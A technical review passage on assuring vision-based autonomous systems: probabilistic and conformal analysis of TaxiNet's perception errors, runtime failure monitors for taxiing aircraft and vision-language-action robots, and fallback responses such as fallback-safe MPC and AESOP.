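Engineers can use the probability of each estimate instead of a set of possible estimates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for a 24-layer version of TaxiNet that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then used 11,108 images from Boeing to count how often the network confused one class with another. Dividing each row of these counts, known as a confusion matrix, by its total gives the probability of each estimate. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the heading.

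| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network. They form a Markov chain when combined with a simplified model of the aircraft's motion and a simplified controller that goes straight or turns left or right. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely the chain is to reach a failure. The aircraft fails if it crosses the edge of the taxiway, 8 m from the centreline, or points more than 35° away from the taxiway's direction.

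Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. The network correctly places it in the centre with a probability of 84.2%, and to the left with 1.0%. The controller turns right if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", or if it is "left" with a heading of straight or left. The probability of a right turn is therefore

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

The turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. Another right turn would take it past the heading limit. In that state, the network estimates a central position with a probability of 33.9% and a left one with 0.1%, so the same calculation gives

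0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

The probability of failing in this way within two steps is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing, because the network is much more accurate when the aircraft points left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects an image if certain values inside the network match patterns from earlier mistakes, and then takes a new picture. About 82% of the images passed. Using the error rates for those images, the two-step probability falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. The model checker handled 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. The probabilities come from a limited number of images, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the result. They could not get beyond four steps of that computation in two hours.

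A probability of failure is more informative than a worst-case proof, but these figures describe a very coarse model, in which a single turn shifts the heading by a whole class. The model also draws each error independently of the last, given the state. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of images. If errors are independent, the probability that it is wrong on two images in a row is 1%. If all the errors come from one run in ten, in which a low sun makes the network wrong on every image, the probability is 10%. A Markov chain built from the same confusion matrix gives 1% in both cases. Contracts avoid this problem because a correctness proof covers every order of errors.

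### Which errors are harmless

In a companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out, without using any images, what the network has to get right. They modelled the controller and the motion as a finite set of states and let the estimates take any value. They first checked that the aircraft is safe with perfect estimates, so that any remaining failure must come from perception. An algorithm then worked backwards from the failures and ruled out every estimate after which the network could no longer prevent a failure. The remaining estimates define the weakest assumption. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if its sequence of estimates satisfies this assumption.

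With three classes each for position and heading, there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and pointing more than 11.7° to the right, three of them are acceptable because they make the controller turn left, which is the only safe action. One is correct, one has the correct heading but a central position, and one has the correct position but a straight heading. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

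Such requirements are easier to meet than the usual demand that every estimate be correct. The network's estimate of the first of these states is exactly right 31% of the time and acceptable 74% of the time, based on the error rates measured on Boeing's images and treating position and heading errors as independent. The network would still cause a wrong turn or no turn on about a quarter of the images, so it does not satisfy the assumption, and the safety proof does not apply to it. Boeing uses the requirements to help specify what a network must do.

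The calculation scales well for a model of this kind. With 101 position classes, the controller and motion had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the algorithm took 82 seconds. Another version of the assumption refers only to estimates, so it can run as an online monitor without access to the true state. This works because the modelled aircraft starts from a known state and moves without disturbances, so the commands so far determine where it is. In a gust of wind, they no longer would. The monitor is also strict, and the probability that it stops the aircraft tended towards 1 as runs grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

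### A bound for the whole run

A 90% conformance on single images guarantees little about a run of a thousand images. Conformal prediction can give a bound for the whole run, but dividing the risk among the time steps requires many calibration runs when runs are long. A total risk of 5% over 100 steps requires at least 1,999. Adding up the risks, known as a union bound, allows for the case in which violations at different steps always happen in different runs. Real violations tend to cluster in a few bad runs, so the true risk is usually far below 5% and the bounds are wider than necessary.

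Treating each run as a single data point avoids this. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe a score by Cleaveland and colleagues that reduces the errors e_1 to e_T of a run to one number:

max(w_1 e_1, …, w_T e_T)

An optimiser uses separate runs to choose the weights that minimise the resulting bound. Each run yields one number, so 19 runs are enough for a 95% bound, however long the runs are. Ma and colleagues use this method for the prediction errors of a learned dynamics model, but it also works for perception errors.

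The weights depend on time, whereas perception error often depends more on where the machine is. Geng and colleagues therefore divided the states into regions. For each region, they took the largest error in each calibration run and applied conformal prediction to these maxima. The regions share the total risk, so the method still needs a union bound, but over a few regions instead of every time step. Splitting a 5% risk equally among seven regions requires at least 139 calibration runs, compared with 1,799 for 90 time steps.

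Geng and colleagues chose the boundaries between regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It favoured tight bounds in regions that the system visits often and early, since early errors have the most time to grow. They then calibrated the bounds on different runs from those used to choose the regions. A reachability tool computed where the system can go if every error stays within the bound for its region. With a probability of at least 95%, an entire new run stays inside the computed sets. This guarantee covers the real perception network as well as the controller, as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

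The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images, which they blurred. The table compares the best result for the time-dependent weights with regions that have equal shares of the risk.

| Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
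|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

Using seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller but took five times as long, because the tool has to follow a separate branch for each region that a reachable set overlaps. Using two regions gave worse results than using none, probably because each region still combined places with very different errors.

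In the other test, a one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using LiDAR. The tool proved that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls with state-dependent bounds, compared with 20.0 cm with time-dependent ones. The improvement is small, and both computations took around 200 hours. Here most branches came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep the number manageable. A limit of 100 branches gave the same proved distance as a limit of 300 in half the time, but a limit of 25 reduced the distance to 9 cm.

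### When conditions change

All these results depend on the conditions in which the engineers collected their data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much a confusion matrix can change with lighting. Counting only the four classes the paper prints, TaxiNet's estimate for one combination of position and heading was right on 964 of 1,056 images in bright light but only 499 of 1,147 in the dark. For another combination, the counts were 475 of 562 in bright light and 125 of 1,094 in the dark. A Markov chain based on the bright images would badly underestimate the risk at night.

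The paper's remedy is to analyse each scenario with its own matrix and then link the analyses. This means finding a risk ε such that, if the aircraft begins a scenario with at most a risk ε of failing in any scenario that could come next, it also finishes with at most that risk. Ten scenarios in a row, in any order, then carry a total risk of at most 10ε. This method handles changes between conditions that the engineers have sampled, but not a condition for which they have no matrix.

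Geng and colleagues present the blurred images in Mountain Car as a test under distribution shift, since the network was trained on clear ones. However, the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment shows that calibration can make up for a network that works badly in new conditions, provided the calibration is done in those conditions. If the blur got worse afterwards, the 95% guarantee would no longer hold.

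*Refining Perception Contracts* also names distribution shift as a limitation, but its output helps manage the problem. Light and sun angle are measurable, so an operator can make the conditions covered by the proof part of the operational design domain and check whether today's conditions are among them. This works only for factors the engineers varied, so the contract for the landing system does not cover snow on the runway or dirt on the lens. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step in which engineers check the finished guarantee against data from the place where the system will operate. Its model still draws a new environmental condition at every time step, so it does not represent a low sun that persists for the whole run.

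### Error bounds before and during operation

Measurement-robust barrier functions, the safety filters that add a margin for perception error, depend on the same kind of bound. If the true error exceeds the bound, both the filter and the offline proof lose their guarantee. The filter applies its margin at every step, even when the estimate is perfect, whereas an offline proof shows whether the controller can tolerate the errors without modification.

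As with other offline proofs, a new controller needs a new proof. A conformal bound may also need new data, because a different controller takes the machine to different states, with different perception errors. Engineers cannot reuse a contract directly in a filter, because a contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, whereas a filter has an estimate and needs the set of true states that could have produced it.

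## How does an online monitor tell that a vision-based controller is failing?

An online monitor raises an alarm when its observations resemble those that preceded past failures, or when they differ from normal operation. The most successful monitors so far learn from whole runs of the closed loop. Monitors that only detect unusual images raise false alarms over harmless changes and miss failures in ordinary scenes. The guarantee for an alarm threshold usually limits false alarms but does not cover missed failures.

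### What a monitor can watch

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitors that analyse a network's input, its internal values or its output. In a closed loop, the operating conditions and the likely outcome of the run also matter.

| What the monitor watches | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| Camera image | The image is unlike the training images |
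| The network's uncertainty or internal activations | Several networks disagree, or the activations resemble those from failed runs |
| Operating conditions | Light, weather or place lies outside the operational design domain |
| The whole loop | The system went on to fail from similar situations |

An unfamiliar image may be harmless, so a monitor that reacts to unfamiliarity alone can raise false alarms. Cloud cover, for example, greatly changes the colours in a picture of a runway. But Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that TaxiNet fails from almost the same states under an overcast sky as under a clear one, because shrinking the image removes most of the difference.

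A familiar image may also be dangerous. On a clear morning, TaxiNet mistook a painted strip at the side of a simulated runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. From the same starting state at night, the strip was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied safely. (Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline itself, and the aircraft failed only at night.)

Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar data. Unfamiliarity still matters in some cases, since a network whose training labels don't include dogs cannot correctly classify one that runs across the road. But in a control loop, a wrong prediction may be harmless because later corrections can make up for it. A correct estimate may also come too late to help if the aircraft is already close to the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

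### Finding TaxiNet's failures offline

To train a monitor for the whole loop, engineers need images labelled by what happens next. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, obtained such labels by changing one term in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation that safety filters use. A filter's value function assumes the best possible action at every step. Theirs assumes the action that the vision-based controller π actually takes:

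V_π(x) = min{ g(x), V_π(f(x, π(x))) }

If V_π is negative, this controller will take the aircraft off the runway, although a better one might not. Calculating V_π requires only the controller's action at each point of a grid of states, not a formula for the camera, so the researchers rendered an image at each point in a flight simulator and ran the network on it. They also computed the unsafe states for an aircraft with perfect perception. The additional failures with the network were mostly near the edges of the runway, where the camera captures little of the runway if the aircraft is pointing outwards.

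Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, turned this analysis into an online monitor. They computed 12 unsafe sets, covering three runways at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies. Each set, computed on a grid of about a million states, contained the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within eight seconds. They then drew 20,000 random states for each of the 12 conditions, rendered an image for each state and automatically labelled the image as unsafe if the state lay in the unsafe set. They trained a classifier on these 240,000 images to output the probability that an image is unsafe. During operation, the classifier needs only the current image.

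The classifier was tested at 5 pm, a time of day missing from the training data, on the three training runways and two new ones. It detected between 90% and 97% of unsafe images, depending on the runway and the weather, and classified 90% to 98% of all images correctly. Most errors occurred in states close to the boundary of the unsafe set, where nearly identical images can have different outcomes. The classifier also made errors on a new runway with yellow lines. These lines caused errors in TaxiNet, but none of the training runways had them.

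In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates V_π and also takes the time of day and cloud cover as inputs. Computing the unsafe states took about 15 hours for one runway, compared with 19 hours on a grid. Simulating a million runs would have taken about 70 days.

They also used conformal prediction on unsafe images alone to set an alarm threshold that limits the share of unsafe images the detector misses. Mootz and colleagues later did the same for filters. For a detection rate of 99.5%, the detector had to raise an alarm whenever the estimated probability of failure reached 1.9%. The table shows averages over all five runways in evening light.

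| Alarm threshold | Unsafe images detected | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, without calibration | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The second row falls short of 99.5% because images from a new runway or time of day are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The two new runways were at Newark and San Francisco. At Newark, the detection rate was 98.1% under a clear sky. At San Francisco, it was 99.9%, but the detector classified only about 71% of images correctly because it raised false alarms on nearly three in ten. Recalibration, which requires labelled images from the new runway, corrects the low detection rate but not the false alarms. The bound also applies to single images from randomly chosen states, not to whole runs.

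### Comparison with prediction error and uncertainty

The researchers compared their unsafe sets with the states that other monitors would flag. One of these monitors flags an image if TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than a threshold. Although this monitor is idealised, since it needs the true state, it flagged states from which the aircraft recovered and missed states where a small error grew into a failure. Changing the threshold did not fix this.

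Another method uses disagreement between several networks, as UNISafe does. All five versions of TaxiNet, trained from different initial weights, agreed on a wrong estimate in one corner of the state space, so the method missed the failures there. Near the centre, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe. A third method, SCOD, measures how much an image differs from the training data in its effect on the network's weights. It did better than the other two but still misjudged many states on the left side of the runway.

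These results support labelling images by the outcome of the whole loop. However, the comparison includes only maps of flagged states, with no detection rates for the alternatives, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### What the fallback achieved

Gupta and colleagues' fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image, until the detector accepts an image or the aircraft stops. On one test runway, this cut the share of states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%. With the 2024 detector, the share fell to 14.83%, which is 42% below the original 25.75%. The detector slowed the system from 33 to 25 images a second.

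At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m to stop even if the detector flags every image, which is too slow if the aircraft is about to cross the edge. The simulation may also exaggerate the benefit of slowing down, because its equations of motion make the turning rate independent of speed. At half speed, the simulated aircraft turns twice as sharply over each metre, whereas a real aircraft with its nose wheel at a fixed angle follows the same curve at any speed.

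Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that steers by noisy GPS readings whenever the detector raises an alarm. It reduced the unsafe set considerably, but it needs a second source of data on the aircraft's position.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

A monitor can also check whether the system is still in its operational design domain. Engineers can learn the limits of that domain with Scenic and VerifAI, which Fremont and colleagues used to test Boeing's taxiing system. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program might allow any time between dawn and dusk, several types of cloud and a starting position within a few metres of the centreline. VerifAI samples scenes from the program, simulates them and checks each run against a formal requirement, such as staying within 1.5 m of the centreline.

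In 2022, Torfah and colleagues showed how to learn a monitor from simulated runs labelled in this way. Their monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it meets the requirement. It may use only quantities that are available during operation, which excludes the true position that the simulator provides. The method then searches for runs that the monitor judges wrongly, adds them to the training data and retrains the monitor. They tested the approach on a driving task.

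Such a monitor, like the perception contract for landing, covers only the factors that the engineers varied. For example, if the Scenic program doesn't vary the colour of the lines, the monitor will not learn to treat yellow lines as dangerous.

### Reading the activations of a vision-language-action model

Engineers can train a monitor on recorded runs labeled as successes or failures even when they cannot compute an unsafe set on a grid, as with a robot that follows instructions in a kitchen. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a small network this way. At each step, the network reads the activations just before the last layer of the robot's vision-language-action model and outputs a failure score. The vision-language-action model itself stays unchanged.

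SAFE labels every step of a failed run "failure". If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp also gets this label. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network to make the highest failure score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful run by a margin. A second loss term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. The network thus learns roughly when a failure begins, without anyone marking the moment.

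The table compares the two methods with one that detects unfamiliar activations by their Mahalanobis distance and one that measures how much repeatedly sampled actions differ. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 50%. In each cell, the first number is for tasks in the monitor's training data and the second is for new tasks.

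| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar activations | 67% / 51% | 79% / 63% | 64% / 61% |
| Spread of sampled actions | 61% / 60% | 67% / 61% | 60% / 59% |
| SAFE | 82% / 78% | 87% / 80% | 79% / 64% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85% / 83% | 89% / 89% | 86% / 71% |

OpenVLA and π0, two other vision-language-action models, performed the same set of simulated tasks, and π0.5 performed a different set. With OpenVLA, the detector of unfamiliar activations did no better than guessing on new tasks, presumably because a new task produces unfamiliar activations even when the run succeeds. Park and colleagues also tested a general vision-language model that monitored the robot's camera images. With OpenVLA, it reached 71% and took 2.3 seconds per step, whereas Hide-and-Seek reached 84% and took a millisecond.

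### What an alarm threshold guarantees

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and several other monitors set their thresholds by functional conformal prediction, which treats a whole run as one data point. Engineers compute the average score of successful runs at each time step. For each run in a second group of successful runs, they find the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average. With 19 such runs and an accepted false-alarm risk of 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest of these amounts. If the margin is 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is more than 0.25 above the average for that time step. The threshold changes over time, which is useful because scores also rise at difficult moments in successful runs.

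A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of ever triggering an alarm, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This bound does not cover failed runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. TaxiNet's detector was calibrated only on unsafe images, so its bound limits missed failures but not false alarms, and a detector that flagged every image would satisfy it.

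Engineers could also bound how often a monitor misses a robot arm's failures by calibrating it on failed runs. They would need enough recorded failures, and they would have to assume that future failures will resemble them. That assumption is harder to justify for failures than for successes, because a run can fail in many ways, some of which may not have happened yet.

### Two scores are better than one, or earlier

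FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) needs data only from successful runs and combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce these numbers on successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations. The other score measures how widely the actions vary when the controller generates several for the same observation. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

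Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, tested each score separately on π0.5 in simulation. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, for which guessing gives 0.5. On familiar tasks, the unfamiliarity score reached 0.87 and the action score 0.79. On new tasks, the unfamiliarity score fell to 0.66, while the action score was 0.84. So an unfamiliar scene may simply mean a new task, and requiring uncertain actions as well avoids some false alarms.

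*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also combines two scores, but raises an alarm if either is too high. The monitor computes one score from the current image. For the other, a network predicts the latent state that the proposed actions will lead to, and the monitor scores that state before the robot moves. The same scene can therefore score low with one proposed movement and high with another. The table gives results for one set of simulated tasks. The alarm time is the percentage of a failed run that has passed at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as 100%.

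| Monitor | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 68.7% | 64% | 86.9% | 38% |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 81% | 86.6% | 52% |
| ReAP, current image only | 74.4% | 45% | 83.8% | 47% |
| ReAP, predicted state only | 76.4% | 41% | 83.1% | 46% |
| ReAP, either score | 77.0% | 33% | 86.5% | 40% |

With OpenVLA, FIPER was the most accurate monitor and the slowest, while ReAP was much faster and somewhat less accurate. The rules for combining the scores probably explain part of this difference. If each score has a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, requiring both to trigger keeps the overall chance at 10% or less, while accepting either can raise it to 20%. Looking ahead helped a little with OpenVLA and hardly at all with π0, where SAFE did about as well as ReAP.

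An early alarm is of little use if it is inaccurate. One older monitor in the same test raised an alarm after only 16% of the run with π0, but its balanced accuracy was 53%. Results also vary between studies. SAFE's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA is 69% in this test but about 80% in the tests by Park and colleagues, which used the same set of tasks but different false-alarm settings.

### How many failures a monitor catches, and when

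Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed a monitor that measures progress instead of risk. It uses a progress probe, a weighted sum of π0.5's activations. They fitted the probe on successful runs to predict the share of the task that remains. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe's output is 0.8 at that point, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold. The probe needs no examples of failure and takes 0.03 milliseconds per step.

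They also measured how many failures each monitor had caught by a given point in the run, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The version in the table had extra training on these tasks.

| Monitor | Caught by halfway | Caught by three quarters | Caught by the end | Average alarm time |
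|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, current step only | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

At this rate of false alarms, even the best monitor missed 23% of failures. Most of the alarms came in the second half of the run. Alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning the robot had before a failure. If a robot spills coffee 40% of the way through a run and the alarm comes at 60%, the monitor has detected the failure only after it happened.

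On a real robot arm, the progress probe separated failed moments from successful ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.92 on five of six tasks. On the sixth, pouring coffee beans, its AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations hardly change. A probe trained without this task scored 0.84 on it, so the single-task figures, each based on 20 runs, are probably unreliable.

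### Watching the actions alone

Some monitors examine only the network's commands, so they need no access to the network itself. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) describes speed limits as the most common check of this kind. The study tested three image-based controllers in simulation, all smaller than OpenVLA or π0. The table again uses AUROC to show how well three measures separated failed runs from successful ones.

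| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands change direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk, i.e. how abruptly acceleration changes | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent changes of direction indicated failure in all three controllers (ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy), probably because a controller that keeps reversing makes no progress. Jerk was useful mainly for VQ-BeT, which chooses its movements from a fixed set and so tends to jump between them. Diffusion Policy, by contrast, generates smooth movements even when they are wrong. Speed violations were of little use. Enforcing the speed limits did not significantly change success rates, since most failures were ordinary movements that did not accomplish the task. Gupta calculated these measures over complete runs, so the results don't show how early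 the measures could trigger an alarm. ACT also performed a different task from the other two, which makes the comparison between architectures less certain.

### When conditions change

A threshold calibrated in a tidy laboratory may be wrong in a cluttered kitchen, because successful runs score differently there. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, prepare SAFE for such changes with contrast sets. They add a soft toy to the scene, change the background or rephrase "pick up the cube" as "grab the cube", and let the robot repeat the task. They then train the failure score and calibrate the threshold on both these runs and the original ones.

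The table shows the F1 score under changed conditions, averaged over many thresholds. F1 combines the share of failures that the monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real robot, π0 | Real robot, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

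SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in every column, but on the real robot with π0 both scored lower than a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule is useless in practice, and F1 favours it because the metric does not count successful runs correctly left without an alarm. Even so, a score of 0.54 means that the monitor missed many failures, raised many false alarms or both.

Contrast sets help only with changes that the engineers thought of. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

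### How a monitor differs from a filter

A monitor assesses the situation, while a safety filter also assesses each proposed action and can replace it. The monitor's value function V_π is negative wherever the current controller will fail. This includes every state where the filter's value function V is negative, and usually many more. An alarm is still useful in those additional states because a different controller could prevent the failure, but where V is already negative, it comes too late for any controller to do so.

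Unlike V, V_π depends on the controller, so retraining the controller changes which images are dangerous, and engineers have to label them again. Probes on a vision-language-action model have the same problem, because further training changes the model's activations.

In exchange, most of these monitors need neither a state estimate nor a dynamics model during operation. ReAP is the most similar to a safety filter, since it predicts the effect of the proposed actions and can raise an alarm before the robot carries them out. But it doesn't propose a safer action, so the robot still needs a fallback controller or a person to take over.

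## What happens after the alarm, and does it prevent the failure?

An alarm prevents a failure only if some response can still avoid it and the system carries out that response in time. Some controllers guarantee this by keeping an escape plan ready at every step. Most monitors for vision-language-action models have no such plan. In a large simulated test, acting on their alarms usually led to worse results than ignoring them.

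The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends that monitors trigger before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. At 20 m/s, the car from the section on safety filters needs 25 m to stop. If the delays add up to half a second, it travels another 10 m before it starts to brake. It then needs 35 m in total, so an alarm 30 m from the obstacle comes too late, even if it is correct.

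### Stop, hand over, switch sensors or escape

Stopping is the simplest response, but it isn't always safe. For example, a drone can't safely stop and land on a busy road. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) first looks for a recovery path that passes a safety check. If it finds none, it brakes, even if braking would fail the check.

Stopping safely also leaves the task unfinished. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that received faulty route commands. The cars completed 44% of missions with or without a Simplex-style safety layer that reacted only to local dangers, such as collisions. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%.

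Handing over to a person takes longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s that doesn't slow down while it waits for the driver covers 54 m in 2.7 seconds and needs about 79 m in total to stop. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.1 seconds, perhaps because test drivers were already watching the road.

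The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. But drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

A system can also switch to another source of information. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a vehicle that detects unfamiliar objects switches from neural networks to geometry-based object detection. The robot in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces a lost camera view with predicted images. When the predictions fail a reliability check, the robot continues in a mode it learned for missing views. Switching helps only if the fault doesn't affect both sources. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensing or timing fault can disable the monitor and the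 fallback together.

The fastest response is to follow an escape plan that the controller computed before the alarm, because the machine can start it at the next control step.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) extended it to vision systems that may fail without warning. The controller makes two plans at every step. The nominal plan pursues the task using the network's state estimate. The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, which consists of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. For a taxiing aircraft, this set contains the states in which it is stopped on the runway. While following the fallback plan, the controller may use only measurements that remain reliable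 when the network fails, such as the aircraft's speed.

The two plans must begin with the same action, so that after taking it the controller can still follow either one. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan, which it computed from the last trusted estimate. Otherwise, it makes two new plans. A valid fallback plan always exists at this point, because the rest of the old one still works.

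The fallback plan has to allow for errors in the last trusted estimate. In the paper's taxiing test, the controller accepts errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading, and the aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centreline. Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², stopping in 12.5 m. If the network estimates that the aircraft is pointing straight down the runway, its true heading could be 7° outwards, and it could drift 1.5 m sideways while braking. Adding the possible position error gives 2.8 m. Braking is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if the estimated position is within 3.2 m of the centreline.

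This requirement changes how the machine behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A controller that looked for a landing path only after its vision failed came down on the road.

### The monitor must not miss a fault

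The safety proof assumes that the perception error stays within its bound at every step before the alarm. If the monitor misses a fault, the controller keeps planning from a wrong estimate, and its fallback plan may be wrong too. The proof also assumes that disturbances such as wind are bounded, that a valid fallback plan exists at the start, and that the fallback measurements stay accurate.

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit the risk of a missed fault. In each calibration run, they find the first moment when the perception error exceeds its bound and record the monitor's anomaly score at that moment. Later moments don't matter, because the controller should already have switched to its fallback plan. Each run with a fault therefore gives one score. A 5% limit requires at least 20 such runs. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm all the time to meet the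 limit.

The resulting bound covers the safety of the whole run, as long as the calibration runs and the new run come from the same distribution of conditions. The bounds for most robot-arm monitors limit only false alarms, which this bound doesn't limit.

The team trained a network on 40,000 images of a simulated runway on clear mornings, then added rain, snow and other bad weather during some of the runs. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed below the bound at every risk level they tried, and there were almost no false alarms at levels down to 5%. With the risk set at 10%, no aircraft crossed the 6 m limit. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The remaining stops were unnecessary, because a perception error can exceed its bound without leading to a failure. The method doesn't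 allow the aircraft to resume taxiing after an alarm, even if the rain stops.

### Waiting for a language model to decide

Braking is an obvious response to an alarm on a taxiing aircraft. The choice is less clear for a delivery drone that detects an unknown object on its landing pad, because the object may be harmless and the drone may have several options. A large language model can assess such situations, but it takes seconds to produce an output.

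*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model. The detector takes about 0.05 seconds to compare a description of the scene with descriptions from normal operation. If the scene is unfamiliar, the detector triggers the language model, which either lets the drone continue or chooses one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field.

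To keep these options reachable while the drone waits, AESOP plans a path to each one and requires all the paths to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. The drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and then takes the path the model chose. Fallback-safe control needs only one shared action because its response is already fixed when the alarm comes.

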